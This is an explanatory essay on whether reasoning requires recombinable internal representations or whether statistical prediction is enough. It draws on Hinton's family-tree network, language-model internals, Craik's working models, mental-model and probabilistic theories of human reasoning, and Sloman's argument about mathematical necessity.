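# Does reasoning need internal representations with recombinable parts, or is statistical prediction enough? The case of world models in neural networks

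## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reasoning is working out new conclusions from what one already knows or supposes. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have disagreed for decades about what a person or a machine must have inside to do it. Some argue that reasoning, and mathematical proof above all, needs internal structures that the reasoner can take apart, rearrange and inspect. Others argue that a system that predicts well enough from past regularities needs nothing more, or that it will build such structures while learning to predict. For most of its history, the debate was about human minds. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made part of it testable, because researchers can read and alter a model's internal activity far more freely than a brain's.

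Two people, Ines and Tom, could know the same large family in different ways. Ines has memorised several thousand sentences about it, such as "Colin's mother is Victoria", "Victoria's brother is Arthur" and "Charlotte has an uncle Arthur". Tom has memorised very few sentences, but he remembers the family tree. Both can immediately name Arthur as an uncle of Charlotte's. Then Arthur marries Margaret, who is new to the family, and Ines and Tom both hear about it. Tom adds the marriage to his tree and can now work out that Colin and Charlotte have another aunt, that Margaret has a nephew and a niece, and that Arthur's parents have a daughter-in-law. Ines memorises one more sentence, but if she only retrieves sentences, she can't answer "Who is Margaret to Colin?" because nobody has told her the answer.

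Ines could catch up with Tom without drawing anything if she learned rules such as "the wife of x's uncle is x's aunt" and could pick Arthur out of one sentence, find him in another and combine the two. Both would then be using a decomposable representation, which need not be a picture. A representation, here, is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. It is decomposable if it has parts that one can separate, replace and recombine, each keeping its contribution to the whole. Tom's tree is also a small world model, an internal representation of the states of some domain and of how they change, which he can use to work out consequences. The idea goes back to the "small-scale model" of the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), and it has competing definitions.

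Ines might also use a simpler rule, such as "women who marry into this family are usually somebody's aunt". This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives the right answer in some range of cases without representing why it is right. A heuristic can be mistaken for understanding until conditions change. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. In its training photographs, the malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

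### Three questions

People often run together three questions that the example raises:

1. Does reasoning require decomposable representations?
2. Can training on prediction alone produce them?
3. Do present language models have them, and use them when they reason?

If reasoning requires representations with recombinable parts, evolution might have supplied them, an engineer might write them in by hand, or training on prediction might produce them because nothing else predicts as well. Even if a large enough stock of heuristics were enough for reasoning, training might still produce such representations, because storing one tree takes less space than storing thousands of sentences.

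Success in one network also doesn't show what another network has learned. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. This result concerns one model and its training, so it does not show that prediction could never produce a map. It certainly does not show that giving directions requires a map when every street is open.

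It is also hard to infer from current models what prediction alone can do, because companies now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is adjusted according to a score for the result. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said, based on talk on Twitter, that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for the earlier prediction stage. A decomposable representation in a current model might therefore come partly from reinforcement learning, and one would have to examine the model before that stage to find out.

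People's accuracy can also differ between problems with the same structure. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people everyday problems with two possible completions, and they chose the right one 71% of the time. Some problems concerned a person who turns around, which does not change what lies north of them. People got 64% of these compass problems right when the landmark was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. If solving one version of a problem and failing a structurally identical one rules out decomposable representations in a machine, it rules them out in people too. The more cautious reading is that people may have such representations and not always use them, and the same may be true of a machine.

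### Networks and how training changes them

A neural network is a large calculation carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the units below by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activity. Training changes the weights. The list of activities across a group of units at one moment is called an activation vector.

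*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes one of the best-known early neural networks, which was trained on family relationships. The relationships came from two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all and 12 types of relationship, such as mother, nephew and aunt. Colin, Arthur and Margaret are from the English tree. The network had one input unit for each person and one for each relationship. When the units for "Colin" and "has-aunt" were switched on, the network was meant to activate the output units for his two aunts. Between input and output, all information about the person's identity had to pass through a group of six units.

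The two trees yield 104 questions of this form, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times. The input represented any two people as equally different, so it gave no information about who resembled whom. But after training, one of the six units mainly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Later layers combined such features. For example, if the person is in the third generation and the relationship is to someone one generation up, the answer is in the second generation.

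Hinton held back four questions from training. The network answered all four correctly in one run and three in another. Eight answers is a small test, but guessing among 24 people would almost never get seven right. Hinton also points out that direct correlations would have misled the network, because in training the person in each held-back question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one.

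This network differs from both Ines and Tom. It stores no sentences, and *Learning to predict the next word* (a lecture by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky) describes it as able to "intuit" an answer in a single pass through the layers, with no explicit inference. But it can learn a new fact, such as a wedding, only through more training, and it has no input unit for a newcomer to the family. It works with features such as generation and family branch, while Tom works with people and the links between them.

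Training works by measuring error. After each pass a procedure called back-propagation works out, for every weight w, how much the error E would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step.

Language models apply the same method to text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With this measure, training moves each candidate's score in proportion to the gap between its target (1 for the right token, 0 for the rest) and its probability. Suppose the text reads "Victoria's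 brother is" and the model gives Arthur 0.2 and James 0.5. If the next word is "Arthur", training pushes Arthur's score up in proportion to 0.8 and James's down in proportion to 0.5. The adjustment passes back through all the weights that led to those scores, and training repeats this over a very large amount of text.

All this is statistical prediction, which means estimating what comes next, or what goes with what, from regularities in past data. The trigram model, a much cruder method that came earlier, is also statistical prediction. It counts triples of words and estimates the probability of c after a and b as count(abc) / count(ab). Hinton and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the sentence "the cat got squashed in the garden on friday". Seeing this sentence should help a model predict "the dog got flattened in the yard on monday", but it doesn't help a trigram model, because the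 counts for "cat" don't affect those for "dog". A network that learns features of words can use what it learned from the first sentence to help predict the second. Since both methods are statistical, the word describes the task and the evidence but doesn't determine what is inside the predictor, and assuming that it does causes a good deal of confusion.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that first turn each token into a vector. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton says that these vectors capture how things resemble one another, whereas two symbols can only be compared to see whether they are the same. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position in the text takes in a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content at those positions.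 Next, a small network processes the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors and passes them to the next layer. The model computes its scores for the next token from the top layer's vector at the last position.

A transformer, unlike the family network, can use the news of a wedding without being trained on it. If someone types "Arthur has married Margaret" into the prompt, the text the model receives, attention can combine that sentence with what the question asks. Editing a fact in the weights, however, can leave related facts out of date. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses "ripple effect" for all the other facts that a model must add, change or delete after such an edit. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an editing method changes Alice's father to Carol, but the model still gives Rose as her mother.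 By the paper's family rule, her mother should now be Carol's spouse, Mary, though the rule is itself a heuristic, since a father's spouse may be a stepmother. The failure looks very much like the Ines case. But it follows an edit to the weights from outside, and the same model might handle the same news well if it were in the prompt.

### Looking inside, and thinking on paper

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. For instance, they could train one on Hinton's six units to identify which generation a person belongs to. Success would show that the units contain this information, but not that the network uses it, which the definition above requires of a representation.

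Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its internal activity and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, if later layers rely on the unit that appears to encode Colin's generation, replacing its value with the one for his grandparents' generation should change the network's answers accordingly. Studdiford and Lupyan ran a similar test on language models. They found some neurons (units) that responded mainly to the specific content of a problem and others that responded mainly to its abstract structure, then disturbed each group. The models encoded both kinds of information, but the content-sensitive neurons contributed disproportionately to the models' humanlike answers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% on the problems, well above the human average, but matched the human pattern of answers less closely. The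 intervention is therefore mostly evidence about why models err as people do, and much less about how the best models get the answers right.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. For example, Arthur is Victoria's brother and Victoria is Colin's mother, so Arthur is Colin's uncle, and Arthur's wife Margaret is Colin's aunt. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multistep reasoning without writing out the steps, but quite good when they could "think out loud". This matters for the third question because the separable parts might be in the written text and not in the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes another part of current systems, the "harness", a program around the model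 that builds its prompts, calls other software and keeps track of the state of a task. The answer to a question about the network can therefore differ from the answer to the same question about the whole system.

### Who has stood where

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, thinks reasoning needs structured representations, and denies that mechanisms which derive probabilities from statistical evidence can explain the discoveries of ancient mathematicians. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took the same side in a well-known 1988 paper on thought and neural networks, as did Gary Marcus, who looks for another idea to combine with deep learning in his Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*. Joshua Tenenbaum also defends structured models in human thinking. People on this side can still use statistics. For example, a 2004 course on MIT OpenCourseWare covered how to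 combine structured representations with statistical inference, with inferences about kin as one case. Sutskever and Hinton are on the other side. Sutskever holds that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it, though he has since conceded to Patel that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Hinton argued in 2025 that language models understand language in much the same way as people do, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked out ways to build symbol-like structures out of activation vectors, is between the two camps.

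## Craik's working models and what psychology made of them

Engineers work out whether a bridge will hold before they build it. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, treated this as a typical piece of thinking and divided it into three steps. The engineer translates the bridge into words, numbers or other symbols. She reasons from those symbols to others, such as a figure for the heaviest load the bridge can bear. Then she translates back, either by building the bridge or by recognising that events match her prediction. By reasoning with symbols, she learns roughly what a real bridge would have taught her.

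Craik pointed out that machines do this too. An anti-aircraft predictor turned an aircraft's movements into gear positions, and the gears then moved to new positions that showed where to aim. He called such devices models, and defined a model as any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He meant that the model works in the same way as the process, in whatever respects matter at the time. The model doesn't have to look like the process. The designers of the Queen Mary used a small ship in a tank, but Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers and looked nothing like the sea. Either model is preferable to the real thing only because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient.

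### The tide predictor in numbers

Kelvin's machine works because a tide is a sum of regular rises and falls, each with its own period. Take an imaginary port with just two of them. The Moon's component has an amplitude of 1.0 m and a period of 12.42 hours, and the Sun's has an amplitude of 0.4 m and a period of 12.00 hours. If both peak at the same moment, the height of the water above its average level t hours later is

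h(t) = 1.0 cos(2πt / 12.42) + 0.4 cos(2πt / 12.00)

In the machine, each component has its own moving pulley, and a wire running over the pulleys adds up their movements. At the start, the two peaks coincide and the water stands at 1.4 m. The Sun's component finishes each cycle 0.42 hours sooner than the Moon's, so the two components drift out of step and come back into step after 12.42 × 12.00 / 0.42 ≈ 355 hours, or 14.8 days. Halfway through that time, the Sun's low coincides with the Moon's high, and high water reaches only 0.6 m.

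The operator can reset the machine to model a different port. If the Sun's component there is 0.2 m and the Moon's is the same as at the first port, she changes only the Sun's setting and gets high waters that vary between 0.8 m and 1.2 m. The machine is literally a decomposable representation. Someone with a table of past tides at the first port can't make the same change, because the table lists only totals. He would first have to separate the Moon's component from the Sun's, and would then have the beginnings of a model.

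A table covering 103.5 days would still predict every later tide at the first port as well as the machine does. In this example, the two components line up again exactly after that time, which is 2,484 hours, or 200 of the Moon's cycles and 207 of the Sun's. Nobody could tell the table from the machine by checking any number of predictions at that port. They would have to change something and see which one still predicted the tides correctly.

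The machine's settings also come from records of past tides. Past data can therefore supply the settings of a working model, though here people chose to give each component its own pulley.

### How a brain could do the same

Craik hypothesised that the brain predicts in this way. Events excite patterns in the nervous system through the senses, those patterns interact and excite others, and the result moves the muscles. Williams (2018) explains how unfashionable this idea was in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*. Behaviourist psychologists explained animal behaviour by learned associations between stimuli, responses and rewards. They objected, among other things, that somebody inside the head would have to read inner representations. Craik's machines are a rather good reply to this objection, because a tide predictor works without anyone inside it interpreting the pulleys, and an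 anti-aircraft predictor connected to its gun wouldn't need anyone to read its answer.

Craik tried to explain why a brain can model far more than a tide predictor can. If you pile up bricks to test whether the whole numbers go on forever, the pile falls over, or you run out of bricks, or you die. These obstacles have nothing to do with numbers. A nervous system avoids most of them because it only has to produce combinations of active elements, not new objects that hold together. We still forget things and fail to connect ideas, but Craik thought that written and spoken symbols could partly make up for that.

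This freedom creates a problem, because a system that can combine anything can also combine things that contradict each other. Craik imagined three neural patterns that stand for A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. They cannot all stay active at once, he wrote, and inconsistency is "a clash in the interaction of patterns". This is the closest the chapter comes to a theory of logic, and there isn't much to it. The patterns will clash only if the connections between them make them clash, and Craik doesn't explain how the connections come to match logic. (Sloman has a more basic objection, which is to treating models as stand-ins for the things they model.)

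Williams quotes a later passage from the book in which Craik says that a brain with randomly connected synapses might become orderly enough as a result of experience. So Craik already allowed that a network could acquire its working models by learning. He presented all this as a hypothesis and hoped that people would accept experiment as "the final arbiter".

### Prediction is what the models are for

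Craik thought that the power to predict was among the most basic properties of thought, and that an animal with a model in its head could try out alternatives without the effort or danger of doing them all. He never set models against prediction, so his work shouldn't be read as a case against statistical prediction.

Williams argues that successful prediction often isn't evidence of a model. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to expect food when the bell rings. Saying that the dog has a small model in which bells go with meals adds nothing to saying that it has learned an association. Craik needed an animal that can work out the results of actions it has never tried, as the engineer can with a bridge that doesn't exist. Williams calls this ability "counterfactual competence". Unlike the tide table, the tide machine has a little of it.

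Williams also came to think this was only part of what Craik had in mind. In an unfinished manuscript, Craik suggested that the brain uses models to make up for its slow signals by predicting events that would otherwise be too quick for it. This kind of prediction is closer to aiming a gun at a moving aircraft than to designing a bridge. If both count as modelling, the boundary between a model and a well-learned association is less sharp than the bridge example suggests.

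### Reasoning by building possibilities

Craik said little about how people get from premises to a conclusion. In *Toward a Unified Theory of Reasoning*, Johnson-Laird and Khemlani (2014) call it odd that he attributed reasoning to "verbal rules" in a casual remark and said no more about it. Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist at Princeton, has argued for decades that Craik should have gone further, and that people also reason by building models.

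The theory starts from the definition of a valid deduction as one whose conclusion is true in every case where the premises are true. According to Johnson-Laird, people follow this definition more or less directly. They imagine one mental model for each kind of possibility that fits the premises, and look for what is true in all of them. Suppose a triangle is to the right of a circle and a square is to the right of the triangle. Someone who pictures the three in a row can see, without needing a rule about "to the right of", that the square is to the right of the circle, which is in neither premise.

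She could have used such a rule, and it would have given the same answer. Correct answers to easy problems therefore can't show which method people use. The evidence has to come from the problems they find hard and the mistakes they make. For example, if told that Ann is a blood relative of Beth and Beth is a blood relative of Cal, many adults conclude that Ann is a blood relative of Cal. They make this mistake because they imagine only a line of descent or a set of siblings, and don't consider that Ann and Cal could be Beth's parents, who need not be related by blood.

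If people build a model for each possibility, problems with more possibilities should be harder. Johnson-Laird and Khemlani describe an experiment with pairs of statements, such as "June is in Wales or Charles is in Scotland, but not both" and "Charles is in Scotland or Kate is in Ireland, but not both". Only two possibilities fit this pair. Either Charles is in Scotland, June is not in Wales and Kate is not in Ireland, or June is in Wales, Kate is in Ireland and Charles is not in Scotland. Among members of the public, 25% drew valid conclusions from problems of this kind. When the statements allowed "or both", which adds possibilities, the figure fell below 10%. Just under a third of all responses described a single possibility that fitted the premises, as if people had built one model and ignored the rest. In another experiment, people did better and worked faster when the same problems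 were presented as electrical circuit diagrams or something similar, though they still tended to overlook possibilities.

People can also use models to reject an invalid argument by finding a counterexample, a possibility in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. For example, a room contains five students, of whom at least three jog, at least three write and at least three dance. It doesn't follow that one of them does all three, though it may seem to. Two students could jog and write, one could jog and dance, one could write and dance, and one could only dance.

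In a test of this part of the theory, people spotted 92% of invalid conclusions that contradicted the premises, but only 74% of those that were compatible with the premises but didn't follow from them. They justified their answers with a counterexample in 51% of the compatible cases and 21% of the contradictory ones. So counterexamples are common but far from universal in the cases where, according to the theory, they should be most useful. Other researchers have built a model-based theory of reasoning without counterexamples, because people so often fail to look for them.

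### Illusions

The most striking evidence came out of a computer program. To keep the amount of work down, Johnson-Laird had assumed that people's models represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. When he and his colleagues put this assumption into a program, the program made some mistakes that nobody had expected. One of them concerns two statements about a table:

- There is a pie on the table or there is a cake on it, but not both.
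- There is no pie on the table or there is a cake on it, but not both.

Could both be true at once? Most people say yes, and the answer is no. The theory explains the error by what people leave out:

| | What people imagine | The same possibilities in full |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | pie; or cake | pie and no cake; or cake and no pie |
| Second statement | no pie; or cake | no pie and no cake; or pie and cake |

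In the middle column, both statements seem to allow a table with a cake on it. In the right-hand column, they have no possibility in common. If the cake is there, the first statement requires the pie to be absent and the second requires it to be present.

The same reasoning applies to a hand of cards. Suppose exactly one of two claims is true. One is that the hand contains a king or an ace or both, and the other is that it contains a queen or an ace or both. The hand can't contain an ace, because an ace would make both claims true. But an ace is among the possibilities that come to mind for each claim, and people don't automatically picture the other claim being false. The theory therefore predicts that people will call an ace possible. Johnson-Laird and Khemlani report illusions about what is possible, probable and permitted, and people tend to be very confident in their wrong answers.

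This is good evidence, because the program made the mistakes before anyone went looking for them in people. Johnson-Laird and Khemlani claim that only their theory predicts the illusions, which would mean that if people have them, they use mental models. That seems too strong for the pie and the cake. Someone who noticed that the cake comes up in both statements would also say that both could be true, without building a model. People tended to get the matched control problems right, so they weren't simply confused, but a heuristic would get some problems right too.

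Experiments with a toy railway come closer to what Craik had in mind, because people have to follow a process from start to finish. *Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) describes a track with a siding and a train of six cars, ABCDEF. Participants read short instructions for moving the cars and had to work out the final order. Many could do it, and they reported imagining the moves one after another. Reversing the train takes more moves than interleaving its two halves (ADBECF), yet people were more accurate about the reversal. The complexity of the instructions, measured by the length of their shortest description in a programming language, predicted how accurate people were.

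Johnson-Laird and colleagues count this result in favour of models that unfold in time, though it is slightly awkward for the simplest version of that idea. If people simulated every move of the railway in their heads, more moves should mean more chances for error. They may instead have simulated a few moves, noticed the pattern and skipped to the end, which would require them to represent the instructions as well as the cars.

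### Probability instead of possibilities

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, also psychologists, think that logic is the wrong standard for everyday reasoning and that people reason with probabilities. Part of their case concerns the word "if". In standard logic, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so "he's angry" implies "if she insulted him, he's angry", even if insults have nothing to do with his anger. People usually reject this inference.

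On the probabilistic account, to judge "if she insulted him, he's angry" you suppose that she insulted him and ask how likely it is that he's angry. The probability of the conditional is then the conditional probability:

P(if A then C) = P(C | A)

Suppose she insulted him on four evenings out of ten, and he was angry on three of those four. The formula gives 3/4. The "if" of standard logic is true on every evening except the one when he took the insult calmly, which gives 9/10, but six of those nine evenings involved no insult. The probabilistic answer is surely closer to what most people mean. The probabilistic account also lets people lower their confidence in a conclusion when they learn new facts, while in standard logic a valid conclusion stays valid whatever one learns.

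The account also explains some apparent errors as sensible guesses. When told that some Greeks are men and that some men are athletes, many people conclude that some Greeks are athletes. This doesn't follow, since the athletes could all be men who aren't Greek. On the probabilistic account, people use heuristics rather than working out what must follow. One heuristic is to give the conclusion the same quantifier ("some", "all", "most") as the less informative premise. These heuristics also work for "most", which traditional theories of the syllogism leave out. But the error doesn't favour either theory, because the mental-model theory also predicts it. A person who builds only one model will tend to put the athletes among the Greek men.

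Johnson-Laird and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the probabilistic account of reasoning. Some studies support its formula for conditionals, to varying degrees, and others don't. In one recent study, only a minority of well-educated people gave judgments that fitted the formula, and only for some kinds of conditional. Another experiment varied how common the things mentioned in syllogisms were, and its results didn't support the account. People also distinguish between "if a wine is Italian, it's red" and the same sentence with "probably" added, which they shouldn't do if a plain "if" already means something probabilistic. Across six experiments on all 64 possible pairs of syllogistic premises, the account's heuristics predicted people's conclusions with what the reviewers call middling accuracy. The reviewers have a stake in the result, since they are the account's chief rivals and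 one of the theories in the comparison is their own program.

The two sides also disagree about what conditionals mean. On some versions of the probabilistic account, a conditional has no truth value when its if-clause is false. Johnson-Laird and colleagues object that this would prove that God exists, because "if God exists then atheism is wrong" is true, so its if-clause would have to be true as well. Some supporters avoid the proof by holding that conditionals are never true or false, only more or less probable, which Johnson-Laird and colleagues find implausible. Supporters also disagree with each other. All five research groups in the review accept the formula for conditionals, one with reservations, but only two, including Oaksford and Chater, think that people judge whole arguments by probability instead of logical validity.

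The mental-model theory has also changed. Most people dislike arguments like "Pat visited England, so Pat visited England or Italy or both". In 2014, Johnson-Laird and Khemlani called this kind of inference valid but silly, because it throws information away. A year later, Johnson-Laird and colleagues called it invalid, arguing that an "or both" statement is true only if each of its three possibilities really is possible. Both explanations fit people's reluctance, so that reluctance supports the theory less than it would if only one definition of validity fit.

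The two theories may disagree partly because they answer different questions. The probabilistic account describes which answers people give but explains little about the processes that produce them. If people are asked to suppose that she insulted him and then judge how likely it is that he's angry, they need some way to do it, and one way would be to imagine a few evenings on which she insulted him. Johnson-Laird and colleagues themselves now think that the processes of reasoning are partly probabilistic. Models seem to be needed most when people explain surprises. If someone pulled the trigger and the gun didn't fire, people tend to think of a reason, for example that somebody had emptied the chamber, rather than only becoming less confident that guns fire when someone pulls the trigger.

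### Does structure make something a model, or content?

Even if people do use models, it's still unclear what makes an internal state a model and not some other representation. Williams, following Craik, says that the difference is structure. The relations between a model's parts match relations in the world, and the system uses this match to predict and act. The second condition is important because almost any two complicated things resemble each other in some way, and most of these resemblances play no role in how a system predicts or acts.

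Mental-model researchers draw the boundary more narrowly. Their introductory page, *What are mental models?*, excludes images, logical formulas, probability distributions and neural networks. It excludes networks, "deep or shallow", on the grounds that they can't represent negation or disjunction, can't be scanned for new conclusions, and usually have a structure fixed in advance. The claim about disjunction is hard to accept as it stands, because a single unit with two inputs, each weighted 1, computes "or" if it switches on whenever the sum exceeds 0.5. We need experiments, rather than a definition, to settle whether a trained network contains something that it can scan. The theory's own models aren't purely pictorial. Nothing in a picture means "not", so Johnson-Laird had to add a symbol for it.

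*Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022) draws on recent work in AI to argue that cognitive models differ from other representations in what they represent. It rejects the leading view among philosophers, that models have a special format.

The two views would often agree. A computer program that evaluates the tide formula has no pulleys, but it stores the two amplitudes and the two periods separately, so it should count as a model on either view. A harder case is a table that lists the tides for every possible combination of settings. It contains the right answer for any port, including ports that nobody has visited. If content alone decides, the table seems to count as a model, even though no part of it stands for the Moon's component. With ten components and a hundred settings for the amplitude of each, the table would need 10²⁰ separate lists of tides, while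 the machine needs ten adjustable pulleys.

In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define a format by the computational transformations a representation can undergo, which makes the term less dependent on pictures and maps. By this definition, the machine and the enormous table differ in format even when they give identical answers, because one can change the Sun's amplitude in the machine and leave everything else in place. Having recombinable parts is then a matter of format, and one can test for it by changing a part and seeing what happens to the rest.

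Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, rejects similarity of structure as the test of a representation. Scientists often learn a great deal from models that are literally false. On this view, something is a representation if it supports inferences good enough for its user's purpose. By that standard, the ordinary tide table is good enough for a harbour master who never leaves the first port. Pesonen still holds that human mental models go beyond "mere statistical knowledge and pattern matching" because they represent objects and relations explicitly and in combination. One can therefore reject Craik's definition of a model and still claim that people think with recombinable parts.

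## Sloman's argument that statistics cannot show what must be so

A toddler who plays with two meshed gear wheels can discover that they always turn in opposite directions, while an older person can work out that they must. Sloman (2011), in *Comments on “The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush”*, used this example to distinguish two kinds of knowledge and complained that most robot designers try to give their machines only the toddler's kind.

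The older person might reason as follows. Both wheels are rigid, and neither can pass through the other. If the left wheel turns clockwise, the teeth on its right-hand side move down. One of them pushes a tooth of the right wheel down too. That tooth is on the left-hand side of its wheel, so the right wheel has to turn anticlockwise. Before these two teeth separate, another two have met, so the pushing never stops.

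This reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the wheels or the number of teeth, so it covers wheels that nobody has built. It does depend on the wheels touching. If someone files off a few neighbouring teeth, there will be moments when the wheels don't touch and she could turn both clockwise by hand. The older person can predict this because contact was one of the steps in the reasoning. The toddler has only seen wheels with all their teeth and has no reason to expect it.

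### Why watching is not enough

Someone could also simulate the wheels, on a computer or in her head, and watch them turn. On Sloman's account, she would learn only what happened this time, as the toddler does. More runs with bigger wheels would only give her more instances. The result also depends on how the simulation was programmed. If the program lets solid objects overlap, both wheels may turn clockwise. To know that the result holds for all rigid wheels, she would have to reason about which features of the simulation produced it, rather than just watch it.

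Craik's working models cannot show what must be so either. A tide predictor gives the height of the water at any hour, but an operator who wants to know why the highest tides have to come 14.8 days apart must compare the periods of the lunar and solar tides.

Real gears can serve either purpose. They are better than imagined gears for finding out what happens, because people imagine machines wrongly. But someone can also use real gears to keep track of where she is while she works out which tooth pushes which. Then it doesn't matter if the gears are made of soft rubber, as long as she reasons about rigid ones. In the same way, a geometer can prove a theorem about perfectly straight lines with the help of a wobbly drawing.

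Sloman was replying to the philosopher Rick Grush, who had said that the brain represents a thing by using a model to stand in for it, much as a flight simulator stands in for an aircraft. Sloman objected that reasoners use information about a thing very differently from the thing itself. For example, you can't fly to another continent in a simulator or make a cake by stirring a recipe. A reasoner needs something she can build, take apart, combine with other things, rearrange and inspect. This is close to the definition of a decomposable representation, with inspection added. Sloman also admitted that a proper case for the difference between the two uses of the gears would require working machines that showed it.

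### Valid reasoning with pictures

Sloman (1971) had argued forty years earlier, in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, that such reasoning can be as valid as logic. He extended the logicians' definition of a valid inference to representations of any kind. Representations R₁, …, Rₙ entail a representation R if, given the rules for reading them, no situation can fit all of R₁, …, Rₙ without also fitting R.

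One of his examples uses circles to stand for groups of people in a room. In the first drawing, the circle for men lies inside the circle for students. In the second, the circle for students doesn't touch the circle for redheads. In the third, the circle for men doesn't touch the circle for redheads. You would have to look around the room to find out whether any one drawing is accurate, but you can tell without looking that if the first two are accurate, the third must be too.

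Another example has two pivoted levers joined by a string that runs round a pulley. An arrow shows which way one lever is moving, and the viewer infers which way the other moves. If she doesn't see it at once, someone can add arrows at the points in between, like the intermediate lines of a proof. Sloman called a proof rigorous only if it also states the rules that justify each step. By that standard, most reasoning with diagrams is valid but not rigorous, because nobody has written the rules down.

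Sloman called pictures, maps and scale models analogical, because relations between their parts represent relations between the parts of something else. He called most of logic and much of language Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege, because they work by applying functions to arguments. An example is "the brother of the mother of Colin". The phrase contains "the mother of Colin", but Colin's mother is not part of his uncle. The phrase has the structure of a procedure for finding the uncle, and does not represent how he is put together.

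Each kind has its advantages. A map of 20 towns gives the 190 distances between pairs of towns, and moving one misplaced dot corrects 19 of them. If the distances were stored as sentences, someone would have to rewrite 19 sentences. But Fregean languages can describe almost anything, while no single kind of drawing would work for politics, music and chemistry. Both kinds have recombinable parts, so Sloman's argument for structured representations doesn't favor pictures over symbols.

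Sloman also pointed out that it is easy to describe a shape with three straight sides that meet in four corners, but hard to draw one. A reasoner who uses drawings therefore wastes less time on impossible plans. But a reasoner who never considers a plan hasn't learned that it is impossible. Sloman asked whether dogs know that they can't fly over obstacles or never consider trying.

### The argument

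Sloman has returned to this subject many times, and one can put his argument together from four premises:

1. Mathematical reasoning gives people knowledge of what must be so and what cannot be so.
2. Necessity and impossibility are not degrees of probability.
3. Systems that learn from statistics arrive only at probabilities.
4. To find out that something is necessary, a reasoner has to operate on the parts of a structured representation.

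Sloman concludes that statistical learning is not enough for mathematical reasoning. This follows from the first three premises alone, and the fourth states what he thinks is missing.

### Necessity is not a very high probability

The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180°. Sloman (2018), in *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?*, describes a proof that Mary Pardoe told him she had found while teaching children around 1970. It turned out that Bernhard Friedrich Thibaut had published it in 1809. Lay an arrow along one side of a triangle ABC, pointing from A to B. Turn it about A until it lies along AC, and slide it to C. Turn it about C until it lies along CB, and slide it to B. Finally, turn it about B until it lies along the first side again. It has turned through all three angles in the same direction, and it now points from B to A, so it has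 made half a turn. (It can't have made one and a half turns, because each angle is less than 180°.)

A system that measured thousands of triangles would also find that the angles add up to about 180°. But, as Sloman says, this wouldn't show that a new triangle with unusual sides can't be an exception. Measurement also can't establish the exact sum. The angles of a triangle with 1 km sides marked out on a calm sea would add up to more than 180° because the Earth is round, but the excess would be less than a millionth of a degree.

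Pólya's conjecture shows how badly a long run of successes can mislead. It concerns how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 has three. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, twelve have an odd number of prime factors and eight have an even number. The conjecture, which George Pólya discussed in 1919, is that for every whole number n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

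According to an old rule of Laplace's, after N successes and no failures, the probability that the next case fails is 1/(N + 2). Someone who had checked every stopping point from 2 to 906,150,256 would have given the next one a 1 in 906,150,257 chance of failing. A good statistician would have been more careful, because the cases aren't independent and the lead of the odd kind rises and falls, with a tie as early as 10. So the example counts against crude extrapolation more than against probability as such. Still, more checking would never have amounted to a proof. C. Brian Haselgrove, on the other hand, proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere, before anyone had found a counterexample. He guessed that one would lie near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹, far beyond the reach of any search.

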